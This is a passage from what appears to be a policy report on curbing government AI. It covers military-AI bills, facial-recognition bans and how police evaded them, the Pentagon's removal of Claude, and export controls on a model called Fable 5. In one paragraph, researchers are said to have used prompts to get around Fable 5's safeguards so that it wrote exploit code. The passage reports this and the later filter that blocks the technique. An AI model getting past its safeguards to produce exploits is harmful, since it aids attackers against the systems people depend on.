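The exceptions are broad. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard by finding in writing that it would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB, review it every year and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. So an official of the agency that wants the tool decides whether it can keep using it. An agency can also avoid these rules entirely by deciding that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

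The early record is poor. Most of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required safeguard information. Homeland Security listed Mobile Fortify as both high-impact and deployed, although ICE had not completed the impact assessment that is supposed to come before deployment. The inventory covers the period before the April 2026 deadline, so these gaps do not prove that agencies broke the rule. But when a similar Biden administration rule was due to take effect in December 2024, OMB gave agencies up to another year for about 200 uses.

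These proposals differ most in which systems they reach. The table applies them to three systems from earlier sections:

| Proposal | Clearview search that flagged Angela Lipps | Mobile Fortify | Maven in the Iran war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language models in federal use | No | No | Only its language models |
| Bachelet's 2021 moratorium | Probably | Probably | Unclear |
| Grok letters | No | No | Probably not |
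| Civilian stop rule | No | No | Yes, after Minab |
| M-25-21 | No | Yes, unless it complies or has a waiver | No |

M-25-21 is the only one of these in force. It does not cover cases like Lipps's, because it binds federal agencies and not a police department in North Dakota.

### Five Senate bills

Between March and June 2026, after the Anthropic dispute and the first strikes on Iran, Democratic senators introduced five main bills on military AI. The table draws mainly on Just Security's comparison, which mentions no waiver in the Schiff or Kelly bills.

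| Bill | Main prohibition or duty | Exceptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | No AI for launching nuclear weapons, for spying on people in the US without a legal reason, or for autonomous killing without "appropriate" human judgment | The defence secretary can waive the last ban in "extraordinary circumstances" | Few oversight duties beyond the conditions for a waiver |
| Gillibrand | Bans on nuclear launch, domestic surveillance and most fully autonomous weapons | Congress can vote to allow a fully autonomous weapon; semi-autonomous and defensive systems are exempt | Senior officials must approve "high-consequence" uses and notify Congress; audits |
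| Schiff | A named commander must answer for each engagement or class of engagements; limits on nuclear use and mass surveillance | None mentioned | Detailed records, protection for whistleblowers, tests with civilians realistically present |
| Coons–Reed | Testing and review, with more human judgment where the risk is higher | Supervised weapons that the secretary finds "safer and more reliable", if Congress does not object | Continuous monitoring and incident reports |
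| Kelly | Commanders must understand a weapon's context and keep "ultimate human responsibility" | None mentioned | Records of targeting decisions; a permanent office on civilian harm |

The Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin (2026) justifies her bans by arguing that some military decisions are too risky to leave to machines, however good the machines are. Gizmodo reported that Schiff's bill would give a human commander the final say over what an autonomous weapon does.

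The most important difference between the bills is what happens if Congress does nothing. Gillibrand's bill prohibits a fully autonomous weapon until Congress votes to allow it. The Coons–Reed bill lets an exempted weapon go ahead unless Congress objects, and Slotkin's leaves the decision to the secretary. Because Congress often does nothing, Gillibrand's bill is by far the strictest for these weapons and the closest to a suspension.

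In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict similarly prefers a vote in Congress to a waiver when a weapon could kill civilians with little human involvement. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, doubts the bills would prohibit much, because Slotkin's does not define "appropriate" judgment and Gillibrand's lets Pentagon officials approve the riskiest uses. He also asks what penalty anyone would face for breaking the law. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association considers the exceptions "very strict", but concedes that a determined Pentagon will find a way around Congress.

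One useful condition in Slotkin's waiver is that the secretary could use it only if the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained people doing a similar job, so someone would have to measure both. Even at an equal error rate, the system would make more mistakes than people if it attacked more targets.

The prohibitions would do little about a system like Maven. As Just Security points out, they don't cover most of the AI likely to affect civilians in war, including software that helps people develop targets. The bills rely on training, testing and records for that software.

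### The defence bill

The most likely route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence policy bill. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version, S. 4784, with a long section on military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the section mostly follows the Coons–Reed bill and was accepted by the committee's Republican majority.

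The Senate text would require that people be able to supervise weapons and shut them off, with manual control as a fallback and a record of how the system selected its targets. It would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and it would ban lethal force without appropriate human judgment, dropping the waiver that Slotkin had included for the latter. It would also ban using AI to "monitor, track, profile or target" people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association found this surveillance ban less specific than the limits in other Democratic bills.

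The same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It also assigns the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds, to check that they work. Without enough staff, the office could end up approving systems it hasn't properly tested, so its budget may matter as much as the wording of the law.

Much of the text repeats Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons, but a statute would be harder to undo. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, warned Congress that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. In a June memorandum, Trump had just ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI quickly (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate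 human responsibility’*).

The House version, H.R. 8800, is looser and would leave the details of most safeguards to the Pentagon. It would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and require the Pentagon to update the directive. The update would have to cover software that supports or materially influences decisions about using force. The House Armed Services Committee put these measures in the same part of its draft as a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says the Pentagon would need "some kind of governance" for the strike-planning tools it used in Iran.

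Neither version would suspend a system. A repeat of Minab would go into an incident database, and Maven could keep running.

The bill then got stuck for reasons unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version on 14 July in protest against the war with Iran. The vote to begin debate was 50 to 46 in favour, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its version by 216 to 212 on 22 July (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). House Republicans had arranged to attach a bill, already stalled in the Senate, that would impose stricter identity checks on voters (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

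*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the House bill with the Senate committee's draft, which were still the two texts available in mid-October. On 12 November Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on weapons technology shared with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). Delay is normal for this bill, and Congress usually votes on a compromise in December or January. None of these limits is law yet, and negotiators could still weaken or drop the AI sections.

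### Would a pause do more good than harm?

Defenders of military AI warn that China and Russia will not stop just because the United States does. Brookings notes that a widespread belief in a Cold War-style contest with China could slow or prevent regulation. The argument is strong for air defence, where software has to react faster than a person can, and Gillibrand's bill exempts defensive systems. It is weak for policing, because China gains nothing if ICE goes back to checking documents by hand. Rivals can also agree to limits that suit them both. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

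The objection that people make terrible mistakes too is harder to answer. In August 2021 American forces watched a car in Kabul for hours, mistook its driver, an aid worker, for a bomber, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Suspending AI would return its work to people like them. Senior figures still want people in charge. Vice President JD Vance, for example, told Air Force cadets to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. But his advice is about who should be responsible for decisions, and it does not show that people make fewer errors.

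A rough calculation helps show when a pause is worthwhile. Suppose a tool does 10 units of good and 4 units of harm a month, and a six-month pause lets the agency find a fix that halves the harm. The agency loses a net benefit of 6 units a month during the pause, or 36 units in total. The fix then prevents 2 units of harm a month, so the agency makes up the loss 18 months after the pause ends. If the tool was doing more harm than good, the pause is a net benefit from the first day.

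The best argument against suspending a useful tool is that a pause is unnecessary if the agency could find the same fix with the tool running. London's police, for example, arrest hundreds of wanted people a year with live facial recognition, and they can measure false alerts while the cameras run. The argument fails when an agency won't test a system without the threat of losing it. The gaps in the federal inventory suggest that this is common.

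Forethought worries that during a long stop, agencies will lose the skill to use AI and then adopt it in a panic. A suspension can avoid most of this if it covers only real decisions and lets staff keep practising on old cases and in exercises. Staff who rely on AI can also lose the skill to work without it. An army that has forgotten how to plan strikes without Maven cannot safely switch it off, even when Maven is failing. The military's difficulty in removing Claude during the Iran war suggests that this problem has already begun. Senators Kelly and Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a separate bill that would make the Pentagon study how AI affects its people's abilities, including whether they retain their skills.

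Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Governments would struggle to verify an international pause because satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether a drone's software chooses its own targets. Within a country, inspectors with security clearances could check a system's records, and Schiff's bill would protect staff who report violations. These measures would only partly solve the problem, because an agency could still hide a program from its inspectors. Police use is easier to check, since cases end up in court, but some police have concealed their use of facial recognition from judges.

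Public opinion offers little guidance on a pause, which neither of the following polls asked about. In a 2026 poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75% of Americans wanted people to exercise real judgment over killing in war instead of handing the whole decision to AI. The group campaigns for such limits, and hardly anyone proposes the alternative in its question. The Pew Research Center found in 2022 that 46% of Americans thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society and 27% thought it would be bad.

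An agency under suspension can also get the same output from someone else. A detective who may not run a face search can ask a neighbouring force to do it, and an intelligence agency can buy finished profiles from a contractor instead of running the model. A suspension of a single product is even easier to get around, as OpenAI's quick replacement of Anthropic showed. A better rule would forbid officials to act on an AI system's output, whoever ran the system. Courts could help enforce it by excluding the resulting evidence, though this would put much less pressure on an agency that never intends to bring a case to trial than on police, who need convictions.

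## What earlier bans and halts achieved

In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors banned facial recognition by the police and other city departments, the first such ban in an American city. The ordinance covers both the software and "any information obtained from" it, according to *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. City departments therefore may not act on a match, whoever ran the search, but some officers still asked other forces to run searches for them.

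### City bans

San Francisco's supervisors banned facial recognition by police and other city departments partly in response to an error by a licence-plate reader. In 2014 the reader misidentified Denise Green's Lexus as a stolen car, and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*).

San Francisco's ban required little change from the police at first. They had tested facial recognition from 2013 to 2017 but were not using it when the supervisors voted, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*. The ban exempts the airport, the port and private businesses, and officers can still use footage from private cameras.

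In 2024 the Washington Post used police documents and confidential sources to examine how well bans on police use of facial recognition were working. San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since 2019, and none produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which also has a ban, had made 13 requests to a neighbouring department, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*.

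FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help* describes a method that is harder to trace. An officer sends other departments a "be on the lookout" flyer with the suspect's photograph, and somebody there runs it through facial recognition software. Because the officer never asked for a search, they can deny having used one. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said officers' denials had made prosecutors cautious about filing charges in cases where the prosecutors suspected a hidden search.

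Officers did evade the bans, but few cases are known. The two cities' 18 requests came over several years, while Florida's FACES database handles that many searches in less than two hours. The true number is probably higher, because a ban gives officers a reason not to write their requests down. Even so, the bans probably prevented far more searches than they displaced, at least in Austin, where officers clearly wanted the tool.

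More than a dozen other cities passed bans, including Oakland, Boston and Portland, Oregon. Some places later reversed course or let their restrictions lapse:

| Place | What stopped | Start | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Facial recognition in police body cameras | January 2020 | The law expired on schedule in January 2023 |
| Vermont | Nearly all police use | October 2020 | Legislators added an exception for child sexual exploitation cases in 2021 |
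| New Orleans | Police use | December 2020 | The council allowed searches for violent crimes in July 2022 |
| Virginia | Use by local police without the legislature's approval | July 2021 | Legislators replaced the ban with rules on accuracy and reporting in July 2022 |

New Orleans reversed its ban on facial recognition while murders were rising, and the police then broke the looser rules too. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that Project NOLA, a private non-profit, had been running live facial recognition on its own cameras since early 2023 and sending alerts to officers' phones. The council had allowed police to search for particular suspects, but not to scan everyone in the street continuously. The police chief had paused the alerts in April, shortly before the story came out.

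Facial recognition kept spreading nationally despite the local bans. In a 2020 sample, police in 20% of cities used it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that 32% of US jurisdictions were using it by 2025, with a plausible range of 25% to 56%. City bans don't bind federal agencies, seven of which had run about 60,000 searches by April 2023.

### Did the bans affect crime or wrongful arrests?

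No study gives a good answer on how facial recognition bans affected crime. The closest is *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), a University of Virginia paper on crime rates and bans in Massachusetts. Its design can't settle the question because the pandemic began soon after the first bans and changed crime everywhere. Boston's police also said in 2020 that they were not using the technology, so the city's ban did not end any existing use.

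Studies of cities that adopted facial recognition are only indirect evidence about bans, and their results conflict. In a study of 268 cities, Johnson and colleagues found that violent crime fell after adoption. Gao, in a University of Chicago thesis that used Milwaukee for comparison, found no link between adoption and homicide, assault, robbery or theft.

Wrongful arrests are even harder to study because so few are public. Boston has about 0.2% of the US population, so its proportional share of the sixteen known cases would be 0.03. If Boston has none after its ban, we can infer almost nothing about whether the ban prevented any.

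Virginia would be a better case to study, because its halt covered the whole state, ended within a year, and affected some departments that had been using the software. Better still, a state could withdraw access from departments in random order, log every search, and compare how many crimes each department solved and how many arrests it had to reverse.

### The companies that stopped selling to police

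Within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced limits on facial recognition.

IBM went furthest by giving up general-purpose facial recognition. But in 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics system that includes face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose and would not be used for mass surveillance. Critics could fairly reply that most people thought IBM had given up police face matching.

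Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its Rekognition software, to give Congress time to pass rules. The software's best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, stopped using it. Congress didn't act, and in 2021 Amazon extended the pause indefinitely. The pause covers only comparing faces in criminal investigations. In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition to find things such as weapons and nudity in images. Amazon said its pause was still in force.

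Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governed it, but the promise did not mention federal agencies. In 2024 Microsoft also barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

By 2024 Amazon and Microsoft were still keeping to the terms of their pauses, while IBM had returned to the police market in Britain. American police could still buy facial recognition from specialists such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that the company had run nearly a million searches for US police.

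### Europe's ban on live facial recognition

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for particular missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

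Even then, the ban stays in place unless a country passes its own law allowing such searches. Police also need approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but if the request is rejected, they must stop and delete the data.

The German state of Hesse has used the exceptions. In July 2025 its police began live facial recognition near Frankfurt's main railway station, and they need a judge's order for each person they look for. This is much narrower than London's watch-lists of thousands of people. But the cameras still scan everyone who walks past, so a search for one missing child temporarily removes the whole crowd's anonymity.

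A bigger weakness is that the EU ban covers only "real-time" identification. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned the Budapest Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify people who committed petty offences, including attending a banned march. Petty offences don't fall under any of the EU ban's three exceptions, but Hungarian police send still pictures to a forensic institute to be matched. Civil-liberties groups argued that the matching could be fast enough to count as real-time. If it isn't, the EU ban doesn't apply, and the EU has postponed its separate duties on slower searches until December 2027. More than 100,000 people marched that June, and police later said they would not pursue them.

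### Removing Claude from the government

President Trump ordered the largest recent halt, on 27 February 2026, for the opposite reason: to punish Anthropic for insisting on limits. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that most agencies had to stop using the company's models immediately, while the Pentagon had six months.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, removed Anthropic from its AI platform and its main supplier catalogue the same day. Within days the Treasury, NASA and the government's personnel office had stopped using Anthropic's technology or said they would, according to FedScoop. The civilian halt was brief, because a federal judge blocked the order on 26 March and GSA (2026) restored Anthropic's products. By 6 April federal workers were hearing that they could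 log back in, according to *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (Swift, 2026).

The military found Claude much harder to replace. Before the order, an official had conceded that replacing it quickly would be difficult because rival models were "just behind" in specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). American forces used Claude in the attack on Iran the weekend after the order and were still using it days later, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the Pentagon would need more than a month even to start replacing its Anthropic products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

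A source close to Palantir said it was "simple to swap out the models", according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. But Palantir had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, and had to rebuild parts of the software. Any replacement also needed security approval, and the head of one contractor, RunSafe Security, told Reuters that recertification could take 12 to 18 months.

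Some staff also resisted. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters story, describes Pentagon staff "slow-rolling" the removal of Claude because they were still building workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, expecting a settlement before the deadline. Other staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

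Changing models also carries a safety risk. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, told Scientific American that staff who had learned Claude's typical mistakes might keep looking for those and miss the new model's. The risk is greatest just after a switch, so a rushed replacement could make a targeting system less safe for a while, even if the new model is better on average.

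On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models. Maven had switched "months ago", and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That would be about a month later than Trump ordered, but much faster than a contractor had predicted. Michael also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster. He led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so his account of their preferences deserves some caution. In March an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

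By then the Pentagon had plenty of substitutes. Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September the appeals court upheld the blacklisting of Anthropic (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*), so the company's military business did not return as its civilian business had.

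The episode weakens the argument that governments depend on AI too heavily to stop using a model. A determined president got Claude out of most classified military work in little more than six months, during a year when the country went to war. But the order changed the supplier, and the military kept using AI for the same tasks. Suspending AI targeting would have been much harder, because planners would have had to work without any such model.

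### Why some halts held

The cases are too few and too different to prove what determined their outcomes, but the availability of substitutes seems to have mattered most. Amazon kept its promise, but police bought from other companies. Officers in Austin could turn to a department outside the city. The Pentagon could remove Claude because it had other models, so the removal did not reduce its use of AI. A halt on a particular use, such as identifying strangers in a crowd, would be harder to get around than a halt on one product or in one city.

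Some bans defined the technology too broadly or too narrowly. San Francisco's ordinance technically outlawed city-owned iPhones, which unlock by recognising their owner's face, and the supervisors had to amend it within months. The EU's narrower ban leaves room for nearly live searches. A definition based on what officials do with the software, such as identifying someone who has not agreed to it, would allow the iPhones and cover slower searches too.

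Someone also has to check that police follow the rules. Journalists exposed the outside searches in San Francisco and Austin through public records and confidential sources, five years after San Francisco's ban. Detroit never banned facial recognition, but its rules may be easier to enforce. In 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match. The settlement required an audit of cases since 2017 in which police had used the technology to get an arrest warrant, and a federal court can enforce the settlement for four years. Such an audit could uncover searches that suspects don't know about.

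Penalties work best when they fall on the people who would break the rule. Pentagon staff who thought removing Claude was wasteful mostly complied because, as one official told Reuters, "no one wants to end their career over this". Contractors stood to lose military business. In San Francisco a resident can sue to make the city obey the ban, but the officer who requested a search risks little. The EU allows fines of up to €35 million for breaking its bans, or more for large companies, but lets each country decide whether to fine its own public authorities.

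End dates matter mainly because they determine what happens if nobody acts. California's limit on body cameras expired because legislators did not renew it, while Europe's ban continues until a national parliament votes for an exception. Amazon set an end date but extended its pause indefinitely when Congress passed no rules. Permanent bans may not last either, as Virginia's legislators replaced theirs after a year. A temporary suspension is probably safest with a fixed review date, with the system staying off until an independent body has published its findings and the legislature has voted to resume use.

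## Licensing the companies that build AI

Licensing applies earlier than suspension because it requires a company to get permission before building or selling a model, while suspension restricts the agency that uses it. Most licensing proposals aim at dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which suspending government use would do little to reduce. It is much less clear that licensing would restrain the police or the armed forces.

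### How a licence would work

A licensing law has to specify which models or companies it covers. The simplest criterion is the amount of computation used in training, which a company can estimate before it starts. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains how such a threshold goes out of date. Estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a given level of ability falls range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally dangerous one would take 1/9 as many in two years at the slower rate, or 1/3,600 as many at the faster. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would extend the law to smaller companies.

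A test of what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer, follows the danger more closely. But nobody can run the test until the model exists, and by then someone may have copied it. The best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A law could also go by the developer's revenue, or by what the customer will do with the product. The choice decides whether police software needs a licence at all:

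| Trigger | Clearview's face search | Grok in Maven |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations in training | No | Probably |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | No | Probably |
| Developer's revenue above $500 million | No | Probably |
| Sale for police or military use | Yes | Yes |

An applicant would typically have to submit test results, a plan for handling accidents and proof that the model would be hard to steal. Government scientists or outside auditors would check these claims. If they later found a serious fault, the regulator could revoke the licence. Revoking it works well if the model runs on the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off within hours, but the company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

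### From Altman's testimony to the bills of 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license work on AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license and audit developers. The framework covered the most sophisticated general-purpose models and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

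The facial recognition part would have reached companies like Clearview, but the bill the two senators introduced in September 2025 does not include it. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act applies to developers whose systems cross a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, far more than a face-search program needs. The sponsors still list civil liberties among the concerns the programme would track, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley.

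Congress has since considered several other plans, most of them weaker than a licence:

| Proposal | Who it covers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Developers above the computing threshold | No deployment until the model meets the Energy Department's safety criteria |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Safety reports before deployment; accident reports to the government |
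| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size | Independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Developers of the most advanced systems | Homeland Security could order emergency action against a dangerous model |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Government could block an unsafe release; the company could appeal to a federal court |

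The Senate draft came from talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests and had published no text. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. In the House, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached a vote of the full chamber by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

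The draft Great American AI Act would also stop states from requiring tests before a model's release, though they could still regulate how people use AI, according to Insurance Journal. For anyone worried about how police use AI, that power matters more than the power to require tests.

Existing laws elsewhere go further. The EU requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model. China comes closest to a working licence. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many chatbots to the public. The chatbots' output must also uphold "core socialist values", which gives the state a say in what they tell people. These rules cover services for the public, so they don't restrain the Chinese police.

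### The testing order of June 2026

While Congress debated, the executive branch took more control of releases. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' analyses. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

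The director of the NSA decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can withhold its model but can't see or contest the test, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The NSA is part of the Pentagon and hacks foreign networks. It had kept working with Anthropic after Hegseth moved to drop the company, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). So an agency that uses these models chooses which ones to review, and may study them a month before most other customers.

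Officials finished the detailed framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then the government was also influencing who could use new models. After a government request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June to only a small group of approved customers. In July CNBC reported that the administration was dictating who got access to the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

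*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, and asks which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. "De facto" is fair if companies believe that declining will hurt them, and ten days after the order they had seen what the government could do.

### How Anthropic lost and regained Fable 5

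Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners who used it to find and fix security flaws. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including those on its own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

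Amazon researchers had found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards. The model identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding minor and said that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order did very little to keep this capability from attackers.

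The legal basis was also weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export something and takes effect immediately. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes this as the first export control on access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat access as a release of technology, because a user abroad receives only the model's answers, not the model itself. It also notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries but covered foreigners from every country. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global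 (2026).

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of how the dispute ended, the company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It also promised the government earlier access to major new models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard.

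None of these published commitments concerns domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, so there is no public evidence that the government used the controls to remove Anthropic's limits on those uses. The circumstances still look bad, because the two sides were in court over the supply-chain designation, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability, and Hegseth applauded the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said afterwards that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Trump's order had ruled out a mandatory licence four weeks earlier.

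Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law. Amodei had argued for this days before the letter came, and asked for protection against political favouritism.

### Would a licence restrain the state?

A licence for frontier developers would not cover the arithmetic behind Robodebt, the simple rules that police use in Xinjiang, or small, specialised face-search programs. The language models in Maven would need a licence, but a safety test of Grok would not have corrected the old file that put the Minab school on a target list. Testing also does nothing to prevent deliberate abuse, because a model that passes every test will be better at listing a government's critics than one that fails.

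Licence conditions could reach further. Governments often make arms exporters name the final user of a weapon and forbid its resale, and a regulator could put similar terms on AI sales to police and armed forces at home. Some of the Senate's military AI bills contain rules that would work as licence conditions, as Just Security describes them. A developer could have to:

- sell only for a use that the agency has named in writing, and make resellers such as Palantir accept the same limit;
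- show that the system makes no more errors at that task than trained people do, in tests with a realistic number of civilians present;
- build in records that separate what the software did from what a person did, and open them to an inspector from outside the agency;
- send uncertain results to a person for further review;
- cut off service if the inspector finds a forbidden use.

These conditions would bind every licensed supplier, so an agency could not escape them by replacing Anthropic with OpenAI, but it could still do so by using an open model, buying older software or building its own. The conditions would also penalise the wrong party, since the company would lose its licence for something the army did. Congress would do better to put most of these duties on the agency directly and use licences for what only the supplier can do, such as building the records into the software.

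The same licence would give the government a powerful way to make a developer drop its limits on how its AI is used. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year, and the Pentagon offers it a $200 million contract that allows uses the company considers wrong. If refusing costs only the contract, the company loses 1% of its revenue. If refusing also brings a 5% chance of losing its licence for a year, the expected loss rises by $1 billion, five times the value of the contract. That risk might be enough to make the company accept, even if officials never mentioned the licence.

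For example, Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and talk-show hosts' remarks about Trump, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

Licensing could make it much harder or much easier for the state to find a willing supplier. In the earlier example, five suppliers each had a 90% chance of refusing, so the state had a 41% chance of finding a willing one. If licensing left only two suppliers, that chance would fall to 19%. But if fear for their licences also cut those two companies' chances of refusing to 50% each, the state's chance would rise to 75%.

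A careful law could reduce the danger. It could forbid the regulator to consider a company's contracts, usage policy or public statements, require the same published test for every model, and grant the licence automatically if the regulator misses a deadline. The Senate draft's right of appeal would also help. However, the appeals court in Washington deferred to the Pentagon over Anthropic and might do so again whenever officials cite national security. The danger would also depend on who appoints and dismisses the regulators. In 2025 Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent.

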